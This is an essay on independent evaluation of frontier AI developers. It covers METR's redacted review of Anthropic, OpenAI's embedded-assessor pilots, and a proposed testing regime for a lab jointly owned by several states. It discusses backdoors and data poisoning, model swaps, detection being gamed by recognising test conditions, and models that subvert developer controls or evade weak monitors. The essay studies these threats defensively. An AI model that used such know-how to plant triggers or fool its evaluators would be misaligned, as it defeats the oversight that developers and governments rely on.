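The deeper access mattered most when METR compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The public report, in August, described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

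Anthropic's wording may have been accurate, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. State A could describe a joint model to its partners in similarly careful terms, so the partners would benefit from testers who had read A's internal version.

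### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact any information in METR's published report that was not already public. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe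 without revealing the redacted information.

Redaction had mattered much less a few months earlier, when METR assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from specific exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably that information about how Anthropic makes better models is worth more to a competitor than most details of how it monitors its agents.

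Anthropic gave the same reason, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

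Outsiders know that METR saw more than the benchmark scores and that this additional evidence influenced its estimate. Because of the redactions, they can't tell whether another competent team would have interpreted the evidence differently. That is a realistic possibility, since METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

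Anthropic also narrowed the study midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and the company plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Until they do, the public has only Anthropic's own account of the division.

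### The terms OpenAI agreed with four organisations

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task, though their subjects overlap.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff |
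| Goodfire | Study the models' internals to monitor and debug training | Model internals, examined with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

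Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, and it has a preliminary agreement for a second study on OpenAI's monitoring. Much of this goes well beyond the black-box access that Anthropic had in 2025. The assessors can see how the model changes during training and read the developer's own test results, including failures the developer never reported publicly.

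Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They take no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff may read the models' raw written reasoning and use some of their own tools. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

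Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models, so the public may never learn of a fault it finds in one. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee.

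Apollo has more people and more time, with a team of six working for four months. It plans to write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, and it considers this right an essential part of the pilot (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

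Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule probably applies to the other assessors too, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "employee discussions and attestation" among the programme's protocols.

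Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing the training run. Apollo can report this if the logs show a gap, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation if it has no access to the logs. The rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives management a say over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect. METR's study of Anthropic included remarks from individual researchers, such as one that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Under OpenAI's rule, METR would have needed the company's confirmation or other proof before publishing such a remark.

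Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor, which is also how it looks to Mowshowitz. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. The rules on company auditors would hardly allow an auditor to both check and help a client in this way. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that has recently discussed a sale to the developer is not at arm's length.

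None of this is quite what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the pledge. On 4 December Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". With such narrow access, Apollo might be unable to say whether the models would act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

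Mowshowitz also welcomed the programme, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027.

### Standards for embedded evaluation, and what the law requires

Charnock and colleagues want much stronger terms. They recommend access parity, with evaluators seeing what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If an evaluator asks for more, the company should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. They also want continuous assessments, with evaluators publishing detailed reports at least once a quarter. The reports would cover the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company would keep a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected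 their conclusions.

Continuous access would let evaluators check whether the problems they find have been fixed. In another exercise, lasting three weeks, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. NASA's checkers, by contrast, track each problem until they or the project closes it.

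Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee answer for the company's response and that the company publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government. Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators can inform and embarrass a company but have no power to delay a model.

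More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a shorter list of demands in September, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- The company should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and their reward must not depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
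- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, with prompt and unfiltered access to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they publish them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

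The November agreements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted four organisations, and Transluce can contact the oversight committee directly. The agreements fall short on access, and the rule on employee conversations could make staff less candid. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce accepted terms weaker than those he had endorsed. This probably reflects Transluce's bargaining position more than its principles, because OpenAI could choose among several evaluators, and an evaluator that refused its terms would have had no access.

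The 2026 assessments probably reach only the lower two of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, at which auditors would generally miss intentional deception. The companies chose the evaluators, supplied most of the records and could refuse requests, so they would have had many opportunities to hide something. The programme also would not meet the highest level's requirement that teams share no dependencies, since all four of OpenAI's assessors depend on OpenAI for access.

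The law requires less than these proposals. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law. Charnock and colleagues describe both duties, neither of which gives outsiders the right to work inside the company with an employee's access.

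The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Unlike METR or Apollo, those evaluators would have government backing. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

### What critics say about the evaluators

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. In the November study, a member of METR's team had a similar conflict, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague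 without the conflict review that person's work, but it did not follow the auditors' practice of requiring a gap between checking a company and joining it.

METR's record is the best evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research in ways that led to a catastrophe (METR (2026)). Anthropic had judged the risk to be very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, and wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". It criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, but METR told readers to rely on its original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it.

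Such criticism is good evidence that friendships haven't silenced METR. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if it found something that might stop a release, because METR agreed with Anthropic in both the May and November reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. Social ties may also influence people without their noticing, such as when they decide which explanations to accept without further checks.

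SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need the company's cooperation, and an evaluator in that position might soften its wording to keep its access, much as an audit firm might go easy on a valued client.

Revoking access could damage a company's reputation. Both chief executives made their promises in public, and METR, Apollo and Transluce can all describe the restrictions they face, as Apollo did within three weeks of announcing its pilot. But publicity will deter a company only while it cares about its reputation for safety, and an evaluator that has lost access can't report what it would have found. Charnock and colleagues propose settling access rights and legal protections in advance, which would make withdrawing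 access a breach of contract.

The evaluators are also few. METR studied a whole company's research with fewer than three full-time people, while Intermetrics had 24 checking the Shuttle's flight software in the early 1990s. Evaluator numbers have since risen, with six METR staff at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI. A small team can do well on a narrow question if the company's staff are helpful and the records are good, but it has to trust much of what it receives. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. It proposes that evaluators concentrate on trying to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would use a small team efficiently, but the team could miss dangers that the developer had never thought to make a claim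 about.

The hardest objection to answer is that some of the evidence is unpublished. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the redactions and METR's restricted access among the study's important limitations but still considers its central finding significant. That seems reasonable, because METR published the range of its benchmark estimates and marked where secret evidence mattered, which gives readers more than a conclusion. They still have to rely on one team's reading of the unpublished evidence. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could reduce that reliance while keeping the evidence secret, and Anthropic says it plans to admit several organisations.

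### Which limits would change if the evaluators' state owned part of the model

Several of these restrictions exist mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with other companies. In a joint lab, state B would already own a share of the model its testers examined. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers, but that reason would not justify state A withholding the same evidence from B's government. A and B might still agree not to publish it.

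Transluce's agreement provides for a redacted report for the public and a complete one for OpenAI's oversight committee. In a joint lab, the complete report could go to a council of all the member states. B could then review all the evidence before deciding whether to use the model in its hospitals. But B's citizens would have to trust their government's summary, so they would be no better off than METR's readers are now.

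The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also lose much of its commercial purpose. B would have particular reason to want those results, because A's engineers might use an unreleased model to write code or choose data for the next one. The rule on employee conversations would need a different justification. OpenAI can control what its staff disclose because it employs them, but B would be one of the joint lab's owners. The lab could let engineers speak freely to testers from every member state and give management a chance to reply in the same report. Engineers on loan from A's government might still stay silent if A could punish them at home under its secrecy laws.

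Ownership would not remove the security risks. Anthropic withholds some safety information because malicious actors could use it, and a list of gaps in a lab's monitoring would be as dangerous in B's capital as anywhere else. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take off site. A joint lab could reasonably do all of this if the same rules applied to A's staff. It should be wary of copying OpenAI's power to approve each evaluator without a list of permitted reasons for refusal, since A could reject a demanding tester as a security risk.

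A share in the model would also not supply more experts or make ambiguous data clear. METR had seen the redacted evidence and still thought Anthropic's acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Testers from B with the same records might be just as unsure, and their government would still have to decide.

In one respect, A would have more reason for secrecy than Anthropic has, because B might run a national AI programme and want to use A's methods in it. METR does not train frontier models, so it has little use for Anthropic's methods beyond its own assessments. B's share in the model would give it a stronger claim to see the evidence than METR has, but A would also risk more by showing it.

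## Assigning testers in a lab run by three states

Suppose states A, B and C jointly own a model that A's engineers trained, and it writes weaker security code for some users. Someone in A may have planted this serious fault, or the model may have learned it by accident from bad examples. None of the three governments' testers has found it yet. The governments have to decide who will test the model before release, which most published plans for joint labs don't specify.

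They could choose one of four arrangements:

- Self-testing: A's staff test the model and send B and C a report.
- Remote testing: staff in B and C send the model questions over a secure connection and read its answers.
- Embedded testing: staff from B and C work inside the lab with access parity.
- Combined testing: A's staff test the model, and embedded staff from B and C test it separately. Neither team sees the other's results until both have filed their reports.

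B and C could also send people to watch A's tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as an improvement on a developer's unchecked report. But observers would see only the tests A chose to run. They would also need enough access to confirm that A was testing the right model, and that access may be hard to reconcile with security.

### How often each arrangement would reveal the fault

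B and C will learn of the fault only if a tester finds it and then reports it:

chance of a reported fault = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it.

The numbers in this table are assumptions that illustrate how the arrangements compare. Nobody has measured them in a real lab.

| Arrangement | Planted fault | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing by A | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
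| Remote testing by B and C | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Embedded testing by B and C | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Combined testing, if the teams' misses are unrelated | 0.73 | 0.93 |

A's staff have a 0.9 chance of finding the fault because they know the data and the training runs. If the fault is an honest mistake, they will probably report it. If it was planted, the people who find it may have planted it themselves or may work for those who did, so the chance of a report drops to 0.3.

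Remote testers have little reason to keep quiet but will miss most planted faults. The figure of 0.2 fits Lamerton and Roger's experiments, in which remote tests rarely exposed a planted loyalty. It is probably too low for honest mistakes, many of which show up in ordinary answers. Embedded testers are slightly less likely than remote ones to report what they find, because they work beside A's engineers every day and may not want to embarrass them.

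Under combined testing, the fault stays hidden only if both teams fail to report it. For a planted fault, the chance of a report is

1 − (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.63) = 1 − 0.73 × 0.37 = 0.73.

Under these assumptions, remote testing does worse than self-testing even when someone in A planted the fault. Remote testing would do better only if A's staff reported fewer than about 21 per cent of the planted faults they found.

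B can also work out how much a clean report should reassure it. Suppose testers never raise false alarms and B initially sees a 10 per cent chance that A has planted something. After a clean report from A alone, B should still see a 7.5 per cent chance. The figure would be 8.3 per cent after a clean report from remote testers, 3.9 per cent after one from embedded testers, and 2.9 per cent after clean reports from both teams.

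### How good the outsiders need to be

Let *f*(A) be the chance that A's staff find a planted fault, and *f*(O) the chance that embedded outsiders find it. Embedded testing does better than self-testing when

*f*(O) × 0.9 > *f*(A) × 0.3,

which means that

*f*(O) / *f*(A) > 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3.

Embedded outsiders are more useful than A's own testers if they find more than a third as many planted faults. A's staff find 90 per cent of them, so the outsiders need to find more than 30 per cent. The one-third threshold depends only on how willing each team is to report what it finds. If A's staff reported planted faults as readily as the outsiders did, the outsiders would have to find more faults than A's staff, which is unlikely.

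That is the situation with honest mistakes, so A's own tests are worth keeping. If fewer than a third of serious faults are planted, self-testing will find more faults than embedded testing alone. Most faults in a real model are probably accidents, although a planted one may do more damage. Combined testing gives the best chance of catching both kinds, but the lab has to pay for two teams.

The lab could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. It could plant known faults in practice models, as researchers do in auditing games, and count how many each team found. It would be harder to measure how often teams report the faults they find, because people who know they are in an exercise have no reason to hide anything.

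### When both teams miss the same fault

If one team misses a fault, the other may well be more likely to miss it too. Testers in all three countries will have read many of the same papers and may use the same software, and some faults are hard for anyone to find.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently of each other. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases.

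Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were unrelated. Different students had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers.

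The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so distance had not prevented them. In a later study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such faults. These were small programs, mostly by people with little professional experience, and writing a program is different from testing a model. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that testers in different countries will have different blind spots.

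Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two AI models make the same mistake. It also works for two teams of testers. If *m*(A) and *m*(O) are the chances that A's team and the outsiders fail to report a fault, the chance that both fail is

*m*(A) × *m*(O) + ρ × √[*m*(A) × (1 − *m*(A)) × *m*(O) × (1 − *m*(O))].

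Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and rises as they overlap more.

| Chance of a report under combined testing | Unrelated misses | ρ = 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Honest mistake | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In the last column, the weaker team adds nothing, because the stronger team has already reported everything the weaker one would. For a planted fault, the true figure may be close to 0.63 even if the teams have quite different technical weaknesses. If A's leaders knew about the fault, they might disclose it only when they expected B and C to find it anyway.

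AI tools can add to the overlap, since both teams will probably use models to read and score thousands of transcripts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. Models acting as judges also tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

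Choosing scorers from different model families may help less than it seems. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both scorers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another, the share rose slightly. Each scorer's accuracy mattered more than how different the two were. Similarly, a joint lab would gain little from a weak testing team chosen mainly because it came from another country.

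Testers can catch some shared scoring errors without knowing the right answers. They could ask two scorers whether a reply contains working attack code and, separately, whether it contains none. If both scorers say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, checks of this kind revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The checks can't reveal an error if both scorers give answers that are consistent but wrong.

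B and C should therefore write some of their own tests and control their own scoring software. Otherwise they could depend on A much as Kenya depended on Singapore in one of the exercises Adan and colleagues examined.

### The harm that testers can do

Testers can misuse their access, but the calculation so far counts more access only as a benefit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks when rival states work together on AI safety. The work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

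Testing seems unlikely to advance the most capable models directly, because its main purpose is to measure them. But testers also develop ways to get the best performance out of a model. Asking models to "think step by step" began as such a technique, and some developers later built it into their products. Joint tests may also give partners privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and they could tamper with either.

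For these reasons, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think it is harder for rivals to cooperate on testing than on safety procedures or ways to verify each other's claims, though they don't recommend avoiding it. Their view comes from analysing the risks, not from counting incidents, so it is little evidence of how often a tester from B would betray A's trust.

Leaks are the most obvious danger. An embedded tester who learns how A prepares its training data can remember the method without copying a file. A might prefer to give its partners less access, as the US did in the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed a combat aircraft with allies. Belfield suggests the programme as a possible model for an allied AI project, with the US getting first access and the greatest defence benefit. Limiting access would protect A's methods, but if it reduced the outsiders' chance of finding a planted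 fault below 30 per cent, embedded testing would be no better than self-testing.

Testers could also sabotage the model. Testers who are allowed to train a copy could give it a hidden objective and then substitute it for the original. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from secret changes, calls this a model swap and recommends digitally signing each checkpoint so that anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed. Testers should work on isolated copies, which the lab deletes afterwards, and nobody should be able to turn a test copy into the released model.

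Technical measures offer less protection against testers who present an ambiguous result as alarming to delay a rival's model. Even honest testers will raise false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models contain a planted fault, and that embedded testers wrongly report a fault in 10 per cent of the other 900. They would report 63 real faults and 90 false ones, so about 41 per cent of their alarms would be real. One team's alarm is therefore a good reason to run the test again, but not to accuse A of sabotage.

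The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to respect the laws of the state they inspect and, as far as their task allows, to stay out of its internal affairs. If the state believes inspectors have abused their privileges, it is entitled to consultations. A joint lab could handle complaints about testers the same way, so that state A would have a remedy short of expelling them.

### Keeping the tests and the model private

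B's testers need to examine the model without giving A's engineers their questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. It arises when a model's owner and its evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. If *P* is what each side wants to protect and *R* is what it needs from the other, the problem exists when

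*P*(owner) overlaps with *R*(evaluator), and *P*(evaluator) overlaps with *R*(owner).

All three states own the joint lab's model, but A's staff control it and have secrets about how they made it. B's testers need some of those secrets to interpret their results. A's security staff may want to watch the tests to make sure nobody steals the weights, and they would then see B's questions.

If A's engineers saw the questions, they could train the model to pass, but knowing the test method alone can be enough to cheat. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted some of its cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The cars' emission controls worked less well outside the tests. A's engineers would not need such software if they knew when each test was taking place and still controlled the model.

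Remote tests usually run on the developer's servers, where the developer can record every question. Some companies promise customers not to keep such records, but outside testers may be unable to verify this. Many proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. Under one, the model's owner would read and approve all the evaluator's code before it ran, so A would learn exactly what B was looking for.

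Anthropic's experience offers one reason to let the developer see the tests. After an early outside audit of one of its models, it wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne reply that auditors could get much of this benefit from better information about the model, although the auditors might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew. For example, B's testers could ask A's engineers how they filtered the data without revealing which test prompted the question.

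Several technologies might eventually protect both sides. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes three:

- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their own data secret.
- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a machine whose contents the machine's operators cannot read.

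None of these can yet support everything an embedded tester does. In an early trial of sealed hardware for this purpose, evaluators could run only standard sets of questions, and they still learned the model's architecture (its internal design). For now, a joint lab would probably have to rely on people. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' material and tell each only what it needs to know. In the lab, a small staff trusted by all three states could run a closed test room. They would confirm that A had supplied the signed checkpoint, run B's questions on it, and keep those questions from A.

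Once B finds a fault, A's engineers will need examples to fix it. B could give them half the examples and keep the other half secret to check the repair.

### If all three states train the model

States B and C may refuse to act only as testers, since their engineers would learn more by training the model. But if all three states help to train it, none of them can supply testers who had no part in the work.

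All three states would also have opportunities to plant something in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne think an outsider could corrupt pre-training data by placing harmful text on public websites, but would usually need an insider's help to reach the post-training data. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Searching the data does not always expose such an attack. In another experiment, an AI judge failed to filter out the harmful examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

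The three states could divide the work by training stage. A could prepare and run pre-training, B post-training, and C the safeguards, while staff from the other two states check each state's work. The lab would sign a checkpoint at every handover. If the model began writing weak security code between two checkpoints, investigators would know which state's work to examine first.

The states could test each other's work starting with the lab's first model, and everyone involved would know the system well. But a fault planted in pre-training might have no visible effect until post-training taught the model to follow instructions, so testers comparing checkpoints could blame the wrong state. Testers could also miss faults where two stages meet, as happened with some of the worst faults in the Space Shuttle's software. And if A's and B's staff judge each other's work, both have a reason to be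 lenient.

Rotating the roles between training runs avoids some of this. A and B could train one model while C tests it, then B and C could train the next while A tests. The testers would have recent experience of training but would not have helped train the model they were testing. However, developers reuse data and code from one model to the next. If C planted something in the data for one model and then tested the next, it would be the only state testing a model that had inherited the planted data. Each state would also want to train rather than test when it expected a major advance.

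A permanent international staff would test every model and do no training. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, under which the treaty organisation's secretariat designates the inspectors and its director-general chooses the team for each inspection. A state that requests a short-notice inspection of another state can send an observer, but the inspectors still work for the organisation. A joint lab could hire testers on long contracts, bar them from training work and let their director choose mixed-nationality teams.

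Such a staff would get to know the lab's models over many years, and testers who did not expect to return to a government job would be less exposed to pressure from home. But they would begin with little experience, their skills could become outdated if they never trained a model, and after ten years they might be too friendly with the engineers. They would also need the power to investigate without the member states' approval. The chemical weapons organisation's director-general cannot ask to investigate suspicious activities in a member state without approval from the organisation's governing bodies, according to FDD (2021), a US think tank that campaigns for a tougher policy towards states that break the ban. A similar restriction in the lab would let states under suspicion vote on whether to investigate.

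The permanent staff seem the best choice for the main tests, because the other two schemes keep testers free of training duties for one run at most. They could keep their skills up by training small practice models. For the first few models, the lab would have to rely more on signed checkpoints and, at each stage, on staff from states that had not worked on it. After that, a rotating team could provide the second opinion.

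### Terms for the founding agreement

The founding agreement should give testers from every member the same access rights as A's own testers. They should be able to search the training data, choose checkpoints without notice and train isolated copies. A manager who refuses a request should have to give all three governments a written reason. The agreement should also list the permitted grounds for rejecting a tester.

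The testers should send each finding to all three governments and the lab's director at the same time, together with the training team's reply. A's engineers also need a way to raise concerns without going through A's managers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for confidential reporting channels, which can also be anonymous. In the numerical example, if such a channel raised the chance that A's staff would report a planted fault from 0.3 to 0.5, the figure for combined testing would rise from 0.73 to 0.80, assuming the teams' misses were unrelated. Raising the outsiders' chance of finding the fault from 0.7 to 0.8 would have about the same effect, and might cost much more.

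The testers' budget should cover several years, and each state should pay its share in advance, so that a state that dislikes a finding cannot retaliate by cutting the next year's tests. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a similar budget dispute in 2018. In June, its members voted to create a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that members faced their first budget vote that November because Russia and its allies were challenging the budget, which had usually been approved by consensus.

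The agreement also needs a rule for disputed findings, since even well-informed engineers can disagree for years, as NASA and Roscosmos did. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask the organisation's executive council to clarify the matter. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or is urgent, the state can request a special session of all the members. A joint lab could adapt this in four steps:

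1. Any test team can delay a release for 14 days by filing a finding, with enough detail for another team to reproduce it on the same checkpoint.
2. The permanent staff, or a team from another state, repeat the test. If they can't reproduce the result, the delay ends, but the finding stays on record.
3. If they can, the delay continues for up to 60 days while both sides look for the cause.
4. After that, the release needs the approval of two of the three governments. Any government can still refuse to use the model itself.

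The repeat test makes it harder for B to delay a rival's model by exaggerating. B would have to show its test to the second team, though not to A. The vote prevents A from overruling the other two and B from blocking a release indefinitely. The vote would not work if it were decided by a simple majority weighted by investment, the rule that would give the US control of most decisions in Forethought's plan.

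The same plan would split the encrypted weights so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two thirds of the founding members agreed, which could help to enforce a delay. Forethought proposes the split only if it is technically feasible. It would also be of limited use while A's engineers had a working copy in their own data centre.

A and C could still outvote B over a fault that harms only B. To prevent this, the agreement could give a veto to any state that appears to be the target of a reproduced fault. But B might then describe an ordinary fault as an attack on itself to gain the veto, so the second team would also have to confirm that the model treated B's users worse than other users.
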